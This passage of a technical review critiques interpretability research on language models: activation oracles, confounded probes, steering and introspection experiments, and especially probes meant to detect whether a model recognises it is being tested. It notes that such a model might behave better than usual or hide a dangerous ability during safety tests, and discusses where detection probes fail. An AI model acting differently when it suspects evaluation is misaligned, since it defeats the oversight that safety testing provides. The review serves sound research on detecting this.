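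The source of the knowledge is harder to identify when the verbalizer starts as a copy of the altered subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a copy in one audit, after the subject model had learned from invented documents about flaws in the training of AI systems. The verbalizer sometimes named the fictional study from those documents. This is useful to an auditor because the knowledge came from the subject model's weights, but the activation being described may not have contained it.

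### Experiments that keep the text fixed

A model always has the same activations for the same text. An experiment therefore has to keep the text fixed and change the model to separate what the subject model inferred from what can be inferred from the text alone. Researchers can change the model by training it further, as in the secret-word test, or by adding a direction to its activations.

Jakkli and colleagues added a direction for pirates to a model's activations. At low strength, the generated text was nearly identical to the original, and a language model that read only the text detected no change, but the oracle did. This is evidence that the oracle used the activations, although it is a single example and the researchers had inserted the concept themselves.

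More often, researchers keep only the tokens at the reading position fixed and vary the text before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact removed. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the reasoning for either version. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified the missing fact. This suggests that it relied on the phrase itself, unless the activations there contained no sign of the missing fact, which a probe trained on the same phrases could check. If the oracle had succeeded, the result would have been ambiguous, because attention could have carried earlier words into those activations.

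In another test, they asked the oracle why Qwen3-32B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of the answers were correct and specific. Half of those remained after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.

Bauer and colleagues argue that such tests can underestimate oracles if they supply too few activations. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered from the full text. They also replaced the LatentQA training set with new questions. A language model split a chain of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. This change raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where zero is chance. But a text-only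 baseline is still necessary, because a language model judged which questions the text couldn't answer.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the subject model to draw different conclusions from the same prompts. One copy might infer that users who mention night shifts are nurses, and the other that they are security guards. The reader model, trained on neither copy, would receive activations from each for the same text. If its answers changed with the copy, they would reflect what each copy had inferred. If they stayed the same, a probe trained to tell the copies' conclusions apart would show whether the activations contained the difference. Running the reader model without activations would show what it answers by default. Jakkli and colleagues ran this last test with questions about topics that Chinese models censor, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations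 than with them.

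## Distinguishing a property from its surface cues

A probe uses whatever separates its labelled examples. If examples with different labels also differ in length, layout or source, the probe can score well by detecting one of those differences, even if it barely responds to the property it is meant to measure. Statisticians call a feature that varies with the label a confounder.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a prompt is a test or a real request. The first entry of each activation is 10 for a multiple-choice question and 0 for free-form text, and the second is 1 for a test and 0 for a real request. If the training set contains only multiple-choice tests, at (10, 1), and free-form requests, at (0, 0), the difference of means is (10, 1) and the threshold halfway between the two classes is 50.5. The probe then misclassifies a real request written as a multiple-choice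 question, at (10, 0), which scores 100, and a free-form test, at (0, 1), which scores 1. The second entry alone would classify both correctly, but either entry separates the training classes perfectly, so the training data don't show which one to use. Evaluating the probe on more prompts of the same two kinds wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would classify them all correctly.

### Checks for confounding

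Surface baselines are usually the easiest check, and they have weakened the case for several probes, including those for human difficulty and for a user's age. However, even if a baseline predicts the property well, the probe may not rely on the same features. A baseline that predicts poorly rules out only the cues it uses, so one that uses only length, for example, can't rule out layout.

A second check is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. If the score stays above chance, the procedure is overfitting or benefiting from a choice among many layers. Shuffling doesn't detect confounders such as prompt length, because it breaks the label's link with length as well as its link with the property. The score of a probe that measures only length would therefore also fall to chance. A stricter version shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. If a probe relies entirely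 on length, shuffling labels among prompts of equal length should leave its score about the same.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label from the same 45 options and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

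$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, had an accuracy of 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units had an accuracy of 97.3 percent on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

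Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps it memorise.

Other researchers dispute what the control score means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the control is unnatural and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the model's own representations may help to solve the control task, so the score doesn't measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures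 how few bits it takes to transmit the labels using a probe, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. None of these measures detects a confounder. A probe meant to detect whether a prompt is a test, but which responds only to multiple-choice layout, could still score much higher on the real task than on the control, because recognising the layout takes no memorising.

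A control can target a particular confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, so they must detect something besides position. With Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC was higher than the control's by 0.284 on average, and with Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.263.

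Matched pairs prevent some confounding. The researcher writes two versions of each prompt that differ only in the property, so topic and source can't explain the probe's results. The probe can still use the words that differ between versions as a cue. If one version mentions an evaluator and the other a user, the probe may learn to detect the word "evaluator".

A researcher can also keep whole groups out of training, such as every prompt from one source or every problem of one type. The probe then cannot succeed by recognising groups it saw in training, but it can still use a cue that all the groups share. A separately built dataset is usually a stricter test, though two collections of exam questions may still share a layout that real requests lack. Failure on the new dataset is also hard to interpret, because the probe may only need a different threshold.

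### Does the model recognise a test?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual or hide a dangerous ability. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Asking the model whether it is being tested could suggest the idea, so several groups have tried to detect evaluation awareness in the activations.

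Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, compared a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with surface cues such as prompt length. They built their main probe from about 200 questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. They ran each question with both possible answers and took the difference between the mean activations at the answer token. They then applied the probe to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), averaging its scores over all tokens. At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four sets of deception tests as test-like.

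Nguyen and colleagues' baselines were too weak to support their conclusion that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation and not spurious correlations. The test prompts in SAD are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that word counts separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" and "choices". Noël notes that comparing this result with the probe's is unfair, because the word-count classifier trained on SAD's labels and the probe did not. Still, the result means that any direction related to layout or source could separate these prompts. The random directions were also at a disadvantage, because they were tested at the layer that suited the probe and not at one selected for them.

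*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. The score for each model was

$$\max_\ell \; \lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. This counts an AUROC of 0.2 as highly as one of 0.8, and the best of many layers scores above zero even if the direction is meaningless. The researchers excluded Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, because of concerns that those models had already trained on benchmark questions.

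### Crossing format with purpose

The opening example suggests fixing this by including all four combinations of layout and purpose in the training data. Tests then average (5, 1) and real requests average (5, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the layout cancels out.

Devbunova built such a two-by-two dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026). The benchmark-style tests came from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K question sets. The casual requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, chosen to match the benchmark questions in length. For the third cell, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions. The fourth cell, a stand-in for casual tests, used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

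The usual probe is trained only on benchmark-style tests and casual requests. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that a linear probe on layer 24 classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

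As the opening example predicts, the usual probe misclassified 94.5 percent of real requests rewritten in a benchmark layout, and results were nearly identical at every layer reported. Rewriting real requests in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure, not style. Training on all four cells cut the error on the requests in benchmark layout to 7.2 percent. Devbunova concludes that the new probe had learned the underlying concept.

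### Did the repair work?

Every real request in the dataset began as a ShareGPT message, and every test came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual. The probe could therefore have produced the same numbers by recognising ShareGPT's subjects, or the way DeepSeek-V3 rewrites them, rather than the difference between a real request and a test. The held-out prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so results on them can't show which of these the probe learned.

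The casual tests make me suspect that the probe learned to recognize the prompts' sources. Each of these tests is a single opening line from an everyday dialogue, which rarely contains anything to suggest a test, yet the probe classified all of them as evaluation. They also tend to be shorter than the other prompts, because only the benchmark-style tests and casual requests were matched for length. The repaired probe classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as real use. This is weaker evidence because, although the collections exist to test models, their prompts can read like requests from a malicious user.

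A better test would hold out sources as well as prompts from training. For example, a researcher could train the probe without GSM8K and ShareGPT, then test it on GSM8K questions and requests from another chat collection, presenting each set in both formats. If the probe has learned about purpose, it should still separate the two sets.

Another problem is that the labels record where a prompt came from, not how the model represents it. A person would probably take a request rewritten with options A to D for an exam question. If the model also represents it as one, a probe that classifies it as "evaluation" describes that representation correctly, even though it gets the prompt's origin wrong.

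Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, where they had open models classify the prompts in the two-by-two dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.491, no better than chance, compared with 0.644 on ordinary transcripts of tests and real conversations. Like the usual probe, it tended to classify benchmark-style prompts as tests, whatever their origin. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. The repaired probe therefore separates prompts that the same model can't distinguish when asked. Differences between the prompts' sources are the simpler explanation, though the probe may be detecting awareness that the model doesn't express.

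Nayan and colleagues also report that their own probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' answers below chance. They interpret this as evidence of a representation that survives changes in wording. But a rewrite preserves much of a prompt's subject matter, so a probe that recognises sources could also score well on the rewritten prompts.

### Matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used only 16 matched pairs to find a direction. In each pair, one version tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They tested the direction on real chats from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

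The researchers compute the direction from pairs that control for subject and source, but they test it by comparing a benchmark with a chat collection, which brings back the original confounder. A direction that partly reflects formal or artificial text could therefore pass this test. Heidari and colleagues ran a control with random directions, which rules out that any direction would do as well, but not that a direction for format would.

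They also looked for a link between the probe's score and what the models wrote. Another language model rated each answer for signs that the model thought it was being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed none, and the Spearman correlation between the probe's score and this rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer. For four of the six models, random directions had a higher peak correlation than the probe. Because so few answers mention testing, this comparison can't show much about awareness that a model doesn't express.

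The Olmo developers released copies of their models from several stages of training. The probe already worked on the base model, improved after the first round of training on example conversations, and then changed little. The directions from the later stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The direction is therefore stable, but a direction for format could be just as stable.

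### Do larger models have more of it?

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested the power law with more sizes from each family. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from Llama 3.2 1B, which classified the same prompts correctly only 51 percent of the time when asked. Two checks found no sign that any of the models had memorised the SAD questions.

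Manek also reports that the best layer moved from near the end of the network in small models to near the beginning in large ones. Noël found that the best layer's position is too unstable to support this claim. AUROC varies little between the best layers, so resampling the prompts typically moved the top one across 26 percent of the network, and in one case across 83 percent.

In Noël's main experiment, the size trend depended strongly on the wording of the prompts used to find the direction. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as real use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. For four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the real-use wording could move it from +0.94 to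 −0.82.

Correlations across only four models can easily be extreme, but chance variation in the prompts doesn't explain these correlations. When Noël divided the test prompts in half, each pair of wordings gave a similar slope in both halves. Two other model families also had both positive and negative correlations. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the same pair with different tasks. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models would need at least nine pairs of wordings.

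Noël then tested how well a meaningless direction could do. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two answers to question $i$, the control direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the questions and the method but removes the distinction between test and real use. For four of Manek's Qwen models, each with two ways of formatting the prompt, these directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, measured as distance from 0.5. The published score for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. None of the four models clearly beat the control with both formats.

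The power law held up better than this might suggest. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from picking the best layer, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. But Noël couldn't run the random-sign control on those 15 models, and the original study used only one set of questions to find the direction. Other wordings might weaken or reverse the trend.

### A model with a known but unspoken signal

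All of these studies lack a label for what the model recognised on each prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), built a model that supplies this label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep writing the symbol in its answers but stop discussing evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning.

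The system prompt strongly affects how often the symbol appears. On HarmBench, the symbol appeared in 5 percent of answers by default, in 94 percent when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation, and in none when the prompt stated that it was not one. Without such statements, the symbol mostly tracked exam-like cues. It appeared in nearly all answers to MMLU questions but rarely on safety tests, even though the original model's answers to those tests sometimes included suspicion of being tested.

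The researchers fitted ten linear probes to the original model, so the probes had no information about the symbol's new meaning. They then used the probes to predict whether the new model would write the symbol, based on its activations before that point. They computed AUROC within each dataset, so a probe couldn't score well just by telling benchmarks from chats. The table gives results at the token just before the model starts to reason. EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain prompts with planted hints of a test, and BBH is a set of reasoning problems. The Jacobian Lens maps an activation to the words it tends to promote, and its score here compares words about evaluation with words about deployment.

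| Dataset | Probe from matched pairs | Best probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The best probe came from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested. Its median of 0.66 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked it from ten probes and many token positions. BBH is also confounded, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median falls to 0.53. The probe from matched pairs, built the same way as Heidari and colleagues' probe, did no better than chance on the other three datasets.

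These results are strong evidence against using the existing probes to detect unspoken awareness, particularly since the model relied on fairly obvious cues. They are weaker evidence that the activations lack the information, because training changed the model after the researchers had fitted the probes, and the symbol may partly reflect a learned rule about exam formats. A probe trained directly to predict the symbol, and tested on datasets excluded from its training, would show how much a linear probe could recover.

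### A strict control for difficulty

Difficulty probes need similar checks, since word counts alone predict much of how hard people find a problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) combined two of the stricter checks, using 1,040 planning problems split equally among eight tasks. These tasks included listing the actions possible in a given state and naming a fact that can never become true.

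They first fitted an IRT model to the results of several language models. It gives each problem two difficulties, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and each language model two matching abilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

The first difficulty concerns applying actions and tracking their effects, and the second concerns working out which situations are reachable. The formula multiplies the two chances, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.2, the model solves the problem 18 percent of the time.

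The researchers then trained ridge probes to predict both difficulties from the activations of two Qwen3.5 models. They held out one whole task at a time, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a task and recalling its average difficulty. They also measured four features of each problem: the number of actions, the number of predicates (the kinds of facts it uses), the length of a plan, and an estimate of how many choices each state offers. In the strictest test, they removed everything in the activations that these features could predict linearly. If $A$ holds the activations and $X$ the features, both centred on their averages, the standard way to do this is

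$$\tilde A = A - X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top A$$

The table gives the mean squared error on the held-out tasks, averaged over the two difficulties.

| Input to the predictor | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Activations with the four features removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| The four features alone | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Identity of the task | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Activations, shuffled difficulties | 3.99 | 4.24 |

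Task identity is useless for a task that is absent from training, so 4.00 is roughly the error from guessing the average. After the researchers removed the features, the probe on the smaller model kept 89 percent of its improvement over that error, while the probe on the larger model kept only 31 percent. The larger model's error is then higher than the smaller one's, so the finding by Huang and colleagues that the signal gets stronger with model size holds only before the removal.

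The drop doesn't prove that the larger model's probe relied only on those four features. Problems with more actions or longer plans may differ in real difficulty, and removing the features also removes any information about difficulty that varies with them. The removal still leaves in nonlinear effects and any cue the researchers didn't measure, such as the wording of the question.

After the removal, both probes still had lower errors than predictions from the four features alone, by 0.44 for the smaller model and 0.21 for the larger one. These margins are probably too large. The researchers chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks, an advantage that the predictors without activations didn't have. There were also only eight tasks, and much of the variation in difficulty is between tasks, so a good guess about one or two of them could account for much of the remaining improvement.

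## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Even when a probe passes every check for surface cues, the model's later layers may not use what it reads. Suppose a model stores the difficulty of a question in two entries of its activation, with 1 for hard and 0 for easy in both, and its later layers read only the first entry. A probe on the second entry would be perfectly accurate, yet changing that entry would never change an answer. Because the two entries always match, a researcher can't tell from ordinary prompts which one the model uses, and has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

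### Steering, ablation and swapping

If $u$ is a direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push, steering changes the activation $h$ at one layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

The other kind of test works on activity that is already there. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and a swap replaces it with the corresponding part of $g$, the activation from another prompt:

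$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + (u^\top g - u^\top h)\,u$$

Suppose $u$ is (1, 0), a hard question has the activation (4, 1) and an easy one has (1, 0). Ablation turns the hard question's activation into (0, 1), and a swap with the easy question turns it into (1, 1). Steering with $\alpha = -8$ turns it into (−4, 1), which may be far outside the range that real prompts produce.

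A steering effect shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. If an output score equals $w^\top h$, adding $\alpha u$ to the activation $h$ changes the score by $\alpha\,w^\top u$, which is zero only when $u$ is perpendicular to $w$. A random direction almost never is. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with $w$ is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so a large enough $\alpha$ will still change the score. Steering experiments therefore need random directions of the same length for comparison, and a check that the model still writes sensible text.

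A swap is closer to normal operation because it uses a value that another prompt produced. If replacing a hard question's value with an easy question's makes the model treat the hard question as easy, the natural variation along that direction affects the model's behavior. Hanna and Ameisen swapped whole activations in their test on the animal stories, and this seldom changed the animal, although a probe could predict the animal.

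Neither ablation nor swapping is conclusive by itself. An ablation can have no effect even when the model uses the property, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. If a direction carries both difficulty and prompt length, swapping along it changes both, so either could be responsible for a change in the model's output.

### Steering towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction of their probe for human difficulty while it solved MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They varied the steering strength from −3 (towards "easy") to +3 (towards "hard"). Without steering, the model solved 64.7 percent of the problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at −3. Steering towards "hard" generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although a strength of +1 raised it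 on the hard ones.

One of their examples suggests a simpler reason for the gain. The task is to find how many positive numbers there are, given their sum, the sum of their squares and the sum of their cubes. Both without steering and at +3, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit. At −3, it wrote a short solution with Python code and the correct answer, 64. Lugoloobi and Russell report that steering to −3 produced shorter answers with more code on most questions.

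An answer that never finishes counts as wrong, so anything that breaks the repetition could raise the score, whether or not the direction represents difficulty. If the unsteered model performed as usual, up to 35 percent of its answers could have failed this way. The experiment doesn't test random directions, which might break the repetition just as well. It also doesn't report results separately for the problems on which the unsteered model finished its answer. Because the steered model wrote more code, steering with a direction for Python would be another useful control.

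The result also fits poorly with the idea that the model uses the estimate to decide how much work to do. If it did, mistaking hard problems for easy ones should make it do too little work and fail more often, but its accuracy on hard problems rose. Lugoloobi and Russell steered only this small model and caution that the effects may be specific to it.

### Steering the length of an answer

Merzouk and colleagues ran a more careful test with their probe for the number of tokens remaining. The probe reads all layers at once, so its weights can be split into one direction per layer. They added one layer's direction to the activations at every position while Llama 3.1 8B answered the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, using the same questions and random seed at every steering strength. The table gives the length of the steered answers relative to the unsteered ones.

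| Layer | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.98 | 4.71 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 4.77 | 4.78 |
| 24 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 2.99 |

At layer 24, answer length rose steadily from 0.65 to 1.21 times its usual value as the steering strength increased from −8 to +8. The average answer had 155 tokens at −8 and 283 at +8, compared with 227 without steering. The other layers behaved less predictably. A strength of +4 shortened answers at layer 8, but at layer 16 it made 67 percent of them reach the 1,024-token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and this range after seeing the results for all three layers.

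The text stayed fairly normal within the chosen range. Its average negative log-likelihood, which is higher for text that is less probable under the unsteered model, was at most 0.31 per token, compared with 0.18 without steering. However, Merzouk and colleagues did not check whether the answers were still correct, so some of the short ones may have left out necessary steps.

They also had no random-direction control, and they acknowledge that the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction. There is only weak evidence that it is: they mention that opposite pushes had opposite effects at layer 24, as expected of a direction for length, but reversing any direction reverses the sign of $\alpha\,w^\top u$. For example, a random direction that slightly raised the score of the token that ends an answer would lower it when reversed.

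The result could also come from an overlap between the probe's direction and the direction that makes that end token more likely. Part of the probe's training data came from the last few positions of answers, where few tokens remain and the model is about to stop. If the two directions overlap, steering would change when the model stops without changing any estimate of length. Removing the overlap from the probe's direction before steering would test this explanation. Merzouk and colleagues agree that showing the model uses the estimate would require ablating or swapping natural activity.

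### Steering towards abstention

Zhang and colleagues steered the same one to three entries of the activation that had distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. They first sorted ambiguous questions by whether the model abstained, meaning that it asked for clarification or declined to answer. To find a direction, they combined the activations for 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with those for 100 clear questions, and took the first principal component.

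They then steered the model on 500 ambiguous questions that it had originally answered directly. If $\Delta$ is the direction and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects which entries to change, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

The table gives the share of these questions on which the steered model abstained. The starting rate was zero because of how the researchers selected the questions.

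| Dataset and entries changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, 1 to 3 entries | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| AmbigQA, 100 entries | 38.4% | 58.2% | 28.8% |
| AmbigQA, all entries | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| SituatedQA, 1 to 3 entries | 23.8% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| SituatedQA, 100 entries | 35.4% | 74.0% | 17.6% |
| SituatedQA, all entries | 73.6% | 93.2% | 56.8% |

Subtracting the direction, which changed the same few entries, led the models to directly answer 17 to 56 percent of the questions on which they had abstained.

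These are large effects for so few entries, but the direction mixes ambiguity with abstention. The two groups used to build it differed both in whether the question was ambiguous and in whether the model had declined to answer it directly, so a direction that represented only abstention could produce the same table. Zhang and colleagues also added a suffix to each prompt to reinforce the intended style of response, which probably increased the difference in abstention.

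A better comparison would use only questions that the model had answered directly, some ambiguous and some clear. If steering along the resulting direction still made the model abstain, that would be much stronger evidence that a representation of ambiguity can trigger abstention.

The small number of entries is also less surprising than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that the chosen entries differ much more between ambiguous and clear questions than other entries do. A principal component gives the most weight to the entries that vary most, so changing one of them may account for a large part of the total change to the activations. The experiment lacks a control that changes randomly chosen entries by the same amount.

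### Asking the model about its own answer

If a model could use an internal estimate freely, it might also be able to report it. Dong and colleagues tested this for length by asking chat models to estimate, before answering, how many tokens their answer would have, and by giving base models examples with known lengths. The base models' estimates had a Spearman correlation near zero with the true lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. Probes on the same models' activations predicted the lengths far better. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about their answers than they can explicitly access.

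The comparison favours the probe, which learned from many labelled answers how activations relate to token counts. The chat models were given no such examples, and their training texts probably contained little that would help, because people seldom count in tokens. Probes' training on labelled examples also complicates the claim that models encode economic figures they don't output. In the length comparison, asking for an estimate also changed the prompt, but the researchers compared the estimate with the length of an answer written without that request. A fairer test would show a chat model some of its own past answers with their lengths, then ask it which of two new questions will get the longer answer.

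Models also often fail to act on ambiguity that they can identify when asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, all released in 2025 or earlier, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When given the same questions to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time. They asked even less often when also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

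Su and Cardie measured only written responses, not activations, so their study doesn't show that a model detects ambiguity while it is answering. Asking a model to judge a question may itself prompt it to look for other readings. The recognition rates also overstate how well most models distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, because most models often called clear questions ambiguous too. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100 percent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 instead tended to call questions clear, and recognised only 15 to 27 percent of the ambiguous ones.

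The low rate of clarifying questions is partly due to the prompt, which instructed the model to answer. To test whether a signal of ambiguity goes unused, a researcher could run an ambiguity probe while the model answers normally. If the probe detected ambiguity in questions that the model answered without comment, the signal would be present but have no visible effect on the answer.

### Can a model notice an inserted concept?

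Self-reports are hard to check because nobody knows the model's actual internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments Anthropic ran in 2025 to avoid this problem. They put a known concept into the model's activations and asked the model about it. To get a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the model's activations for a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could insert "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

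Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. The released Claude models Lindsey tested made no false reports in 100 trials without an inserted concept. Some failures were odd, such as the answer "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" when the inserted concept was "ocean". Random directions were harder to notice, and Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, all with directions much stronger than the usual concept directions.

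Several groups have repeated the experiment with open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in detail. The table shows how often each model reported an inserted concept and how often it also named the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald's figures are for the best layer on each measure and leave out incoherent answers.

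| Model | Source | Reported a concept | Also named it | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

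The rates aren't directly comparable because the strengths and scoring differ. Zero false reports in 30 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. Still, the basic effect appears in several model families. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in Qwen-32B even when the researchers inserted the concept only during the first turn, before the model had to answer.

The last two rows are an example of ablation. Removing the direction associated with refusals made Gemma much more likely to report an inserted concept, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction when it denies noticing anything. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, also seems to matter. The base version of Gemma, which has not had this training, reported a concept about 40 percent of the time whether or not one had been inserted.

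### What does the model detect?

Naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection, because adding a direction for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. The yes-or-no report is more informative, and it seems to depend little on which concept is present. When Qwen3-235B reported a concept but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is.

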